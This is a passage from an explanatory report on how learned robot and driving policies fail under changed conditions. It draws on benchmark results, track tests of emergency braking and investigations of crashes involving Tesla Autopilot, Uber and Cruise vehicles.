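| Instruction | 79.5 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| Light | 88.7 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Background | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 99.4 |
| Noise | 75.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 95.9 |
| Layout | 74.2 | 77.6 | 84.5 | 90.2 |
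| All | 69.6 | 79.5 | 84.4 | 94.6 |

The gap between the best model's standard score and its score on altered tasks shrank from 27.5 points to 4.8, a drop of about five-sixths. CogACT2 never trained on the benchmark's altered scenes, but its earlier training was highly varied. It included 9,844 hours of robot demonstrations and about 24 million still images. Software drew a virtual arm into these images, varying the arm's starting pose and the camera position, and then computed the correct movement. The model also expresses its movements relative to the camera.

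An agent-style system in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) scored 95.8 per cent, but on a sample of only 120 altered tasks. Other recent models scored much lower. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that six open models averaged 58.3 per cent with a moved camera and 60.4 per cent with changes to the robot. The model that did best on unaltered tasks scored 40.2 per cent with a moved camera. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 69.2 per cent overall, from 80.4 per cent on the easiest alterations to 53.3 per cent on the hardest.

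Progress on this benchmark has not stopped models from relying on familiar positions. On LIBERO-Pro, a separate benchmark, CogACT2 succeeded in 98.9 per cent of attempts with reworded instructions but in only 32.7 per cent when objects were moved and 33.5 per cent when the task changed. These were still the best results of the twelve models compared. Training on one set of alterations may not help with another. The original OpenVLA-OFT scored 58.9 per cent on the fixed changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, and the version trained on LIBERO-Plus alterations scored 59.2.

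### Walking and flying robots

Policies for walking robots have become robust in a different way, mostly through reinforcement learning in a simulator that keeps changing the physics. One simulated robot has a heavier body, another has weak motors, and a third is shoved from the side while walking on slippery ground. A policy that relies on one exact friction value makes the robot fall in many of these simulations, so training favours a policy that reacts to what the robot's legs sense. The robot also falls often during training, so the policy is trained on the recoveries that demonstrations usually lack.

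Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a four-legged robot this way without cameras. It then walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water, none of which were in the simulator. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild*, added sensors that map the ground ahead and trained the policy to rely on sensing from the robot's legs when the map is wrong, as it is in deep snow or tall grass. Their robot finished an hour-long Alpine hike in about the time recommended for people.

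Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second network to search for disturbances that make a walking robot fall. The search found sequences of small disturbances that made controllers with a reputation for robustness fail, both in simulation and on a real robot. Because the search targeted disturbances that cause falls, the results do not show how often a robot would fall on a building site.

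In the best-known test on drones, reported in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), a system called Swift raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with the opponent or a gate. Swift had not been trained to recover after a crash, as human pilots can. Training with varied physics had made its flying robust, but its vision system relied on the surroundings looking as they had in training, so a change in lighting could still stop it from recognising the gates.

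### When a failure can hurt someone

Benchmarks for robot arms score each task as done or not done. A failure may mean that the gripper missed the object, a tin fell over or the arm ran out of time. In most homes and laboratories, none of these would injure anyone. A 300-gram tin dropped from 10 centimetres lands with about 0.3 joules of energy. The arm can usually stop and try again, so a simple automatic stop works as a fallback.

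The energy a robot can release in a collision or fall rises quickly with its speed, weight and height. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so 5 kilograms of moving arm carry about 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second and 10 joules at 2 metres per second. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres releases about 400 joules, and a one-kilogram drone falling from 30 metres releases about 300, minus losses to air resistance. Cutting the power is also not a safe fallback for these machines, because a walking robot may topple and a drone will fall.

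A robot arm can hurt people even at low speed if it presses someone's hand against a table or is carrying a knife or a hot pot. One LIBERO task is to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it. A policy that reaches for the pot's usual place is harmless in a simulator, but in a kitchen someone's hand might be there. Success rates do not reflect this risk because they do not include force or distance to people. This is why safety standards for industrial robots rely on fences, speed limits and force limits that work whatever the policy does.

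### What is recorded about injuries

Recorded deaths involving robots provide little evidence about learned policies. Layne (2023), in *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths. Most involved stationary robots, and in 78 per cent of cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Factory robots of that period almost always repeated programmed movements, and many could not detect a person at all. The danger came from strong machines moving as programmed while somebody was within reach, whereas a learned policy can also produce the wrong movement.

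No comparable count exists for robots with learned policies. US employers must report deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and the loss of an eye to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They describe the accident but need not state whether a learned policy, a fixed program or a remote operator was controlling the machine. Drone operators must report serious injuries to the Federal Aviation Administration, but those reports have no separate category for learned control either. Carmakers, by contrast, must report certain crashes to NHTSA because an automated system was driving.

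Even less is public about failures that injure no one. No US rule requires companies to publish how often their warehouse arms drop parcels, how often their humanoids fall or how many hours they work between human interventions. Even a complete list of accidents would not give an accident rate without the total hours the robots worked. A short list of known injuries could mean that these robots are safe, that few of them work near people, or that nobody recorded what was controlling them.

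## Track tests of cars on sale

On a closed track, testers drive a production car towards a dummy, a foam car or a road sign under controlled conditions. The car uses its own sensors, software and brakes, so these tests can show whether weaknesses found in research models also exist in products. Most of the tests concern automatic emergency braking, which stops the car if the driver fails to react to an obstacle. With this system the human drives and the machine is the backup, while driver assistance reverses those roles.

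Emergency braking involves sensing the obstacle, deciding to brake, and braking. Manufacturers rarely disclose which of these steps are learned. Sensing usually is learned. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues describe camera and radar perception as trained to recognise real pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The decision to brake may come from a hand-written rule.

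### Pedestrians at night

In 2019, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, drove four cars towards a pedestrian dummy in the dark. None warned the driver or braked in any of 16 runs. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, ran a similar test on 23 cars. More than half failed to detect the dummy or slowed too late, according to Fortune (2022). IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that the worst cars barely slowed in several scenarios, even with high beams.

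Crash data show the same weakness. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads.

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes an IIHS test of whether street lighting and conspicuous clothing help cars brake for pedestrians at night. Three 2023 models approached a crossing at 40 km/h while an adult dummy walked across. The researchers combined four outfits with three levels of lighting and made up to three runs per car in each of 26 conditions, 167 runs in all. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact for the Honda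 and the Mazda, where 100 per cent would mean the car always stopped in time.

| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

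These figures are for low beams. With high beams and a dummy in black, the CR-V slowed by 40 per cent and the CX-5 by 68 per cent on the unlit road.

Neither car ever slowed for the strips. The researchers had attached them to the limbs and joints of black clothing because that pattern helps human drivers recognise a walking person. The Forester stopped in time in every run except one with the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have split the figure into pieces that the software did not recognise as a person. They conclude that either the sensors are inadequate or the detection algorithms are "too brittle". A sensor that works in the dark was not enough to prevent the failures, since at least one of the two failing cars had radar as well as a camera.

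The failure clearly happened at a stage before braking, probably in sensing, which is likely to be learned. But the evidence comes from tests with dummies, and a car that ignores a dummy with reflective strips might still brake for a road worker. Perez and colleagues left clothing out of their own track tests because software trained on real people may not recognize an altered dummy as a person.

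The standard test may also overstate a car's performance. IIHS normally dresses its dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned the second-highest rating at night with dummies dressed this way. Kidd and Spivey warn that using identically dressed dummies may encourage manufacturers to design narrowly for the test.

### Real work clothing, and a car that saw but did not brake

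Road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent material instead of black. In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the dummy wore a high-visibility shirt and trousers like those US road workers wear. The cars were newer versions of the four models from 2019. Each made five runs per condition at 40 km/h, with low beams and no street lighting at night. The table shows the number of runs in which the car avoided the dummy.

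| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothing and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothing. But the Accord warned or braked in three runs with ordinary clothing and in none with high-visibility clothing. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothing group about 8 per cent of the time, so this could be chance. The CR-V's failure with a reflective jacket makes chance a less likely explanation, especially if the two Hondas share detection software.

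Passing five runs is also weak evidence that a car is reliable. The Camry's five successes in a given condition are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

AAA logged the warning and the braking separately, which helps locate the fault. In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Model 3 warned the driver 24 to 27 metres before the dummy in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. The test driver lifted off the accelerator after each warning, as the procedure required, and the electric motor slowed the car at up to 0.2 g. In two of the runs, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

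AAA attributes the three successful runs to this motor braking. But at 0.2 g a car needs more than 30 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so the Model 3 must still have been moving when it reached the crossing point. The dummy had walked clear by 14 to 22 centimetres. Sensing had worked, and the same brakes reached about 1 g in other runs, so the fault lay in the braking decision. The test doesn't show whether that part of Tesla's software is learned.

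The test driver's reaction also contributed to the Model 3's good results at night. The car began emergency braking only 2.4 to 4.0 metres from the dummy in ordinary clothing. Stopping from 40 km/h takes over 6 metres at 1 g, so these runs succeeded because the car had already slowed. If the driver had kept a foot on the accelerator, the system would have had to brake earlier to avoid a collision.

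The Malibu had a different problem. When the dummy wore ordinary clothing, the car warned the driver 17 to 20 metres before reaching it by day but only 9 to 15 metres before at night, and once not at all, which points to a sensing problem. But in two of the night runs, the car started braking from almost the same distance, just under 9 metres. It stopped 1.2 metres short in one and hit the dummy at 35 km/h in the other, where braking peaked at only 0.69 g. Late detection cannot explain the different outcomes. The software may have withdrawn the brake command, or the brakes may have responded slowly.

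### Lane keeping and braking in simulated rain

For AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), engineers sprayed a litre of water a minute onto the windscreens of four 2020 models while the wipers ran. The water disturbed the real camera, unlike the image filters used in simulation experiments. It did not reach the radar, and the road stayed dry, so the tests reproduced only some effects of rain.

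The cars steered themselves along a marked lane at 45 mph (72 km/h). With water sprayed on the windshield, they crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs. The Volkswagen Tiguan left the lane in all four of its wet runs. The Toyota RAV4 left it in two wet runs and in one of its four dry runs. These systems find the lane with a camera because radar can't detect painted lines, so the water probably impaired sensing. The Buick Enclave's steering control was poor even in the dry. It swung from side to side, and swung more widely in the wet, which suggests that its steering corrections overshoot.

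In the braking test, the cars approached a stationary foam car. AAA reports that they hit it in 17 per cent of wet runs at 25 mph and 33 per cent at 35 mph. In dry runs, they had no collisions at 25 mph and hit it in 17 per cent of runs at 35 mph. These results cover three cars and leave out the Tiguan, because its emergency braking turned out to use only radar. The wet figure for 25 mph is based on 12 planned runs, but AAA made only 10 because it stopped testing the RAV4 at that speed after two impacts.

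The RAV4 had five of the six collisions in the wet. The Enclave hit the foam car once in the wet and twice in the dry, and the Hyundai Santa Fe never hit it. A general claim that rain disables emergency braking would therefore be based mainly on one model.

At 25 mph, the RAV4 detected the foam car and gave a warning about 23 metres away, whether the windscreen was wet or dry. In one wet run, it did not brake until it was 7 metres away, instead of the usual 18. In the other, it braked at the usual point but still hit the foam car at 19 km/h. The system may have stopped detecting the foam car after the warning and reduced or delayed braking, but AAA's measurements do not establish this. Dirt and insect remains on the windscreen had little effect and caused no collisions.

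In AAA's 2020 tests, cars using combined steering and speed control hit a simulated broken-down car about two-thirds of the time, at an average of 25 mph (Fortune, 2020). The systems also often switched off with little notice to the driver.

AAA's *Active Driving Assistance* (2025) describes a later test of driver assistance in five cars in real, heavy traffic, where something notable went wrong every nine minutes on average. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) counts 533 such events. The most common was an inadequate response to another car cutting in, which happened once every 8.6 miles, followed by poor lane centring, once every 11.3 miles. Drivers intervened in 110 of the 151 cases of poor centring. Unlike track results, these figures reflect how often difficult situations occur, but only in congested traffic. They do not separate sensing errors from control errors.

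### Altered traffic signs

Researchers have known for years that altered traffic signs can fool neural networks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks also work on cars on sale. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, whose makers they do not name, and drove each towards altered stop signs or speed limit signs, depending on which the car could recognise. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

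The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They succeeded in every run for the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, which made the overall success rate 6.67 per cent. In the original papers, the same attacks succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time on average when researchers computed them on one research model and tried them on another.

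A high success rate on research models did not predict success on cars. The attack with the highest original success rate, 89.8 per cent, worked on none of the cars, while the two that did work had original rates of only 18.9 and 46.1 per cent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs is a major reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack on such a car must hide the sign at every moment when the car could otherwise recognise it. If an altered sign had a 90 per cent chance of going undetected in each of ten independent detection attempts, it would go undetected in all ten only 35 per cent of the time. The researchers calculate that some attacks with reported success rates of 50 to 90 per cent drop to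 6.6 per cent or less when memory is taken into account.

Memory can't be the whole explanation. Of the two cars that recognised stop signs, the attacks fooled the one that remembered them, while the one without memory resisted all six attacks. The commercial networks probably also differ from the research models on which the attacks were computed. Memory can also make a single false detection of a sign persist until the car has passed the spot.

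The failure was in sign recognition, a form of sensing. The manufacturers do not publish how it works, but attacks designed for neural networks succeeded, which suggests that the vulnerable car uses one. The driver could still see the sign, so a missing symbol on the dashboard would not by itself make the car run a stop sign.

The low test speed favoured the cars. At 5 mph in bright sun, they had about 22 seconds to recognise a sign from 50 metres away, compared with less than 5 seconds at 25 mph. Three failed runs in any one combination are consistent with a success rate of up to 63 per cent, so the 28 failures together are stronger evidence than the failures in any one combination.

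### Harder ratings and newer cars

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, has added what it calls robustness layers to its 2026 tests. Some vary how the car reacts, for example by slightly changing the other vehicle's speed or direction. Others make sensing harder with darkness, glare, rain, fog, dirt or unusual-looking road users.

Euro NCAP generally checks the decision and control layers on a track but often accepts data from public roads for the sensing layers. Road data can include real fog and people, but testers can't repeat the same glare or fog for every car, so the failure rates aren't directly comparable between cars. AAA's rain tests did not cover glare because the engineers avoided low sun.

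Perez and colleagues, one of whom works for Euro NCAP, tested one production camera and one radar unit on the layers that a track can reproduce. At night, the camera detected vehicles much less often and estimated their distance and speed less accurately. The radar's performance hardly changed. They conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements without better sensors, by retuning the software that determines how the car reacts. They base this only on the layers they tested, and they expect weather and unusual appearance to affect sensing substantially.

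Euro NCAP scores the car as a whole, so even a harder rating will not show which part is at fault. In the experiment, small changes in the other vehicle's movement, meant to test the car's decisions, slightly impaired detection.

Track results go out of date quickly. In 2024, AAA drove older and newer versions of the same models towards a foam car, five times at each of 12, 25 and 35 mph. The 2024 models avoided every collision, while those from 2017 and 2018 avoided only 51 per cent, according to Dayton Daily News' *AAA research reveals safety progress in vehicle technology*. A software update can improve or worsen the behaviour of a car already on the road, so a result applies to the version that the testers drove. Without an update, an older car keeps its weaknesses. At night, the 2025 Camry avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing in all five runs, but the 2019 model failed all four of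 its runs and may stay in use for many years.

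## Investigations of single crashes

Crash investigators have to reconstruct the hazard, and how the car and the people involved responded to it, from logs, video, wreckage and witnesses, whereas engineers on a test track choose the hazard in advance. With good records, investigators can show second by second how the car made an error that the driver didn't correct, but if the records are poor, it may stay unclear whether the car made an error at all.

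### How to read a crash

Five questions follow the chain from a triggering condition to an injury:

- What condition was present? Weather data, photographs and a survey of the road usually settle this.
- What did the system detect? Only the car's own log or stored images can show it, and often only the manufacturer can decode them.
- What did the system do? It may have steered, braked, accelerated or simply carried on.
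- Did it warn the driver, and how long before the impact?
- What did the human do? Pedal records, phone data and the steering wheel's torque sensor give partial answers. The sensor measures turning force, so a driver can rest both hands on the wheel without registering.

In a crash investigation, it matters whether a record establishes each answer, an investigator inferred it, or an interested party claimed it. How badly people are hurt depends heavily on what the car hits.

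The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, has answered most of these questions for three crashes that killed Tesla drivers using Autopilot. Its report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the Williston crash, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers the Mountain View crash, and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* covers the Delray Beach crash.

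| | Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Truck crossing the road on a clear afternoon | Faded lane line, sun slightly left of the camera's view | Truck crossing the road before dawn, no street lights |
| Speed at impact | 74 mph (limit 65) | 71 mph (limit 65) | 69 mph (limit 55) |
| Was the obstacle detected? | No sign of it in the log | No | Not consistently |
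| What Autopilot did | Held its speed and lane | Steered out of the lane, then accelerated | Held its speed and lane |
| Collision warning or emergency braking | None | None | None |
| Driver's last recorded input | Raised the set speed 1 min 51 s before impact | No force on the wheel for about 6 s | No force on the wheel for 7.7 s |

### Two trucks across the road

Near Williston, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S, which passed under the trailer and lost its roof. Tesla suggested at the time that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky, but the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told the NTSB that glare was not a problem. The car's log contains no sign that the system identified the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. The camera images on the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated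 event, so nobody can check what the camera recorded of the truck.

The system may also have lacked any ability to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found that none had designed the emergency braking in their cars, up to the 2016 model year, to handle crossing traffic. NHTSA closed its own investigation of the crash without finding a defect. The system was fragile by the standard of a competent human driver, who handles a crossing truck easily, but it may have been no better at handling crossing trucks in perfect conditions.

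The driver could have seen the truck in time. The NTSB calculated from a 345-metre line of sight that he had up to 10.4 seconds. NHTSA (2018) measured 226 metres from the crest of the hill to the junction, which gives about 7 seconds at 74 mph. Even the shorter distance was enough, since a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.7 g stops from that speed in about 130 metres. Both times overstate how long he had to respond to the turn itself, because the witness saw the car come over the crest before the truck began to turn.

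Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings to hold the wheel, six of which were followed by a chime. The driver responded each time before the warnings escalated further, and he was able to keep using Autopilot.

The Delray Beach crash, almost three years later, was similar, but its records contain more detail about detection. Tesla told the NTSB that the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and that the camera and radar never identified the same object. Emergency braking required them to do so, and Tesla had not designed it for crossing traffic or high speeds. It was still dark, though the trailer had reflective tape. Nobody tested whether the car would have tracked the truck in daylight, so how much the darkness contributed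 is unknown.

Here the driver had switched on automatic steering only 9.9 seconds before impact. At 69 mph, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds without detected force, so the monitoring could not have helped. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. A driver who waited until the truck moved into the road would have had little margin, because security video shows that this happened no more than about four seconds before impact. The car covered about 123 metres in four seconds, and stopping would have taken about 115 metres under the assumptions used above. Braking late or steering would still have made the collision less severe.

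Both roads had cross traffic, which put them outside the conditions that Tesla's owner's manual gives for Autopilot, but the software allowed drivers to use it there. Tesla said during the Mountain View investigation that such limits don't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable.

### The lane that Autopilot left

In Mountain View, Autopilot did more than miss an obstacle. A Tesla Model X was following another car on a motorway at about 65 mph, in the lane next to a left-hand exit. Between the lane and the exit lay a gore, a paved triangle that traffic is not supposed to enter, with a concrete barrier at its far end. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log:

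- 5.9 seconds before impact and 171 metres from the barrier, Autopilot steered left into the gore. The sensor detected no force from the driver's hands.
- At 3.9 seconds and 114 metres, the car was fully inside the gore and no longer detected a vehicle ahead. The cruise control began accelerating from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75.
- The car hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at 70.8 mph. The driver had neither braked nor steered.

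The line on the right of the gore, which marked the edge of the car's lane, was worn and faded, and the line on the left was more prominent. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost track of the lane or had picked up the left line. Sunlight was also reaching the camera from 6 degrees left of straight ahead and about 26 degrees above the horizon. When investigators drove the route a few days later, the glare was minor and they could see the lines. The NTSB attributed the steering to limitations in the vision software but said the exact reason was unknown.

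This crash fits the idea of a fragile policy best of the three. People could still follow the worn line, but the software steered into the gore, apparently more than once. The driver had told family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards the barrier at this spot. Investigators found two similar movements to the left, on 27 February and 19 March, in 15 days of logs from his morning commutes. The logs had no satellite positions, but his routine suggests that both movements happened near the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he corrected the car within two seconds.

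A game was open on his phone on the day of the crash, and the phone's data traffic in the minutes before impact matched online play. The phone's logs cannot show whether he was holding it. The same policy in the same place had therefore led to two unnoticed corrections and one death, and the main difference was what the driver did.

The Tesla crash was also more severe because the highway authority had not replaced a crash cushion that a Toyota had crushed eleven days earlier at more than 75 mph. The Toyota's driver survived, and the NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if the cushion had been working. Vehicles had struck the cushion at least five times in the three years before his death, so human drivers also made errors there.

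### What "probable cause" means

The NTSB ends each investigation with a statement of probable cause. It does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. For both Florida crashes, the agency found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It cited Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the system let drivers disengage from driving for long periods. For the Delray Beach crash, it also cited Tesla's failure to restrict where drivers could use the system and NHTSA's failure to check for such restrictions.

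Neither probable-cause statement lists the failure to detect the truck. The Mountain View statement is the only one that includes something the driving software did, steering into the gore, alongside the driver's distraction and overreliance. The findings support the conclusion that a system with known blind spots allowed the driver, who was its fallback, to stop watching. People often cite the three deaths as proof of a narrower claim, that Tesla's perception is brittle.

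### Sun glare in Arizona

In November 2023, a Tesla Model Y on FSD hit and killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona motorway near sunset. According to CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, state police said that two vehicles had collided and blocked the left lane. Two people got out of a Toyota 4Runner that had stopped and helped direct traffic. The Tesla then hit the Toyota and one of the two people. Police date the crash to just after 5 p.m. on 27 November and NHTSA to 28 November, possibly because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in universal time.

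Sun glare had also caused the earlier collision, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Carscoops describes video from the Tesla that shows a road hidden by direct sunlight, a car slowing in the right-hand lane, vehicles on the shoulder and a bystander waving at traffic to slow down. The Tesla veered left and then back before the impact. The public accounts don't establish whether the software or the driver steered.

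The driver wrote to police that by the time he saw the stopped cars he had nowhere to go. Police did not charge him because the sun had been in his eyes. Neither he nor the officers mentioned FSD. Tesla linked FSD to the crash in a report it filed with NHTSA seven months later, in June 2024, under the agency's order on crashes involving driver assistance.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines this crash and eight other incidents. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its view, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. The public summary describes those crashes as a group and gives no timeline for the Arizona crash. Tesla began work on an update to its degradation detection the day after it reported the death. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents,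 which the summary does not identify. Tesla settled a lawsuit from the victim's daughter on undisclosed terms, so no court tested the evidence.

Glare seems to have blinded the car and the driver at the same time, so the driver could not serve as a fallback. An earlier warning might have led him to slow down, which is why NHTSA's investigation focuses on whether the system detects when its vision is impaired. But a warning might not have prevented the crash, since the same glare had already caused other drivers to crash in the earlier collision.

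### How a jury divided the fault

A court decides who is responsible for a crash and how much responsibility each party bears. In April 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed control, so the car would not brake for the junction by itself.

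The case, Benavides v. Tesla, went to a federal jury in Miami in 2025. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. The driver had settled separately.

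Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so the company's next step was the federal appeals court.

The 33 per cent is a judgment about responsibility, not an estimate of how many such crashes a better policy would have prevented or how much of this one the software caused. The jury also considered the product's warnings and the way Tesla let people use it, which can be at fault even if the network performs as its designers expect. The Washington Post reported that Tesla had said it could not find key crash data, which a specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered from the car. Without such data, nobody can determine what the system detected and how it acted.

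### Two failures in driverless programmes

Companies testing driverless cars record far more than a car on sale does, so investigators can follow an error through the software.

In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. An employee sat at the wheel to supervise. According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop, but kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

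The software predicted an object's path from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object, often a stationary one. The system did not recognise that it was about to hit her until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph.

The system then waited for one second, because Uber had programmed that delay before any emergency response to avoid harsh braking for false alarms. If the car had immediately braked at 0.7 g, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact, and hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. The supervisor had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before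 the collision.

The unstable labels resemble the fragility that researchers find in learned classifiers. The discarded history and the delay were ordinary engineering decisions, and the unstable labels might have been harmless without them. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its supervisors among the contributing factors.

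On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her at about 19 mph, and she ended up underneath it. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the system had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The car was designed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, with her legs in view of one of its cameras throughout.

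The robotaxi had almost no time to avoid the first impact, and a human driver might also have hit the pedestrian. The dragging was a failure of the fallback, which was to pull over after a collision. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car but very dangerous when a person is under the vehicle, and the robotaxi had to distinguish these cases using perception that had just failed. Exponent judged that an alert human would have known that something had happened and would have checked before driving on. Cruise's first accounts to regulators left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

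### An engaged system is not yet a cause

Several more recent cases have reached the public before investigators have published a reconstruction.

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), the sheriff's office said the driver had reported that a driver assistance system was engaged. The head of Tesla's self-driving programme said that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car reached 73 mph. Both statements could be true, since the driver in the Key Largo crash was also pressing the accelerator with Autopilot on. NHTSA has opened an investigation, but officials have not yet established what the software did.

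On 22 August 2026, a Tesla in Vineland, New Jersey, left the road, crossed a grass median, struck a tree and hit an oncoming SUV, killing its driver. State police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to a partly redacted report from Tesla to NHTSA that lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". The reporting rule covers any fatal crash if such a system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A car at 65 mph travels almost 900 metres in that time, far enough for a driver to take over and then lose control. A software error is possible, but the report does not show that one occurred.

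TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on freeways in October 2025, one in Seminole County, Florida, and one in Mesa, Arizona. Other vehicles then hit them, and both crashes were fatal. Here too, journalists inferred the link to driver assistance by matching redacted reports. Only each car's log could show whether the software braked for something that was not there, the driver or a breakdown stopped the car, or the software stopped it as designed. In the versions the NTSB examined, Autopilot stopped in the lane if the driver ignored every warning.

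### Mechanisms without rates

A good case report can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, which often points to a repair, but not how often it happens, partly because investigators choose cases by their outcome. The two earlier swerves in Mountain View caused no damage and led to no police report, and are known only because the driver later died and investigators read his logs. Nobody has counted the similar swerves that other drivers corrected, or the crossing trucks that other Teslas did detect.

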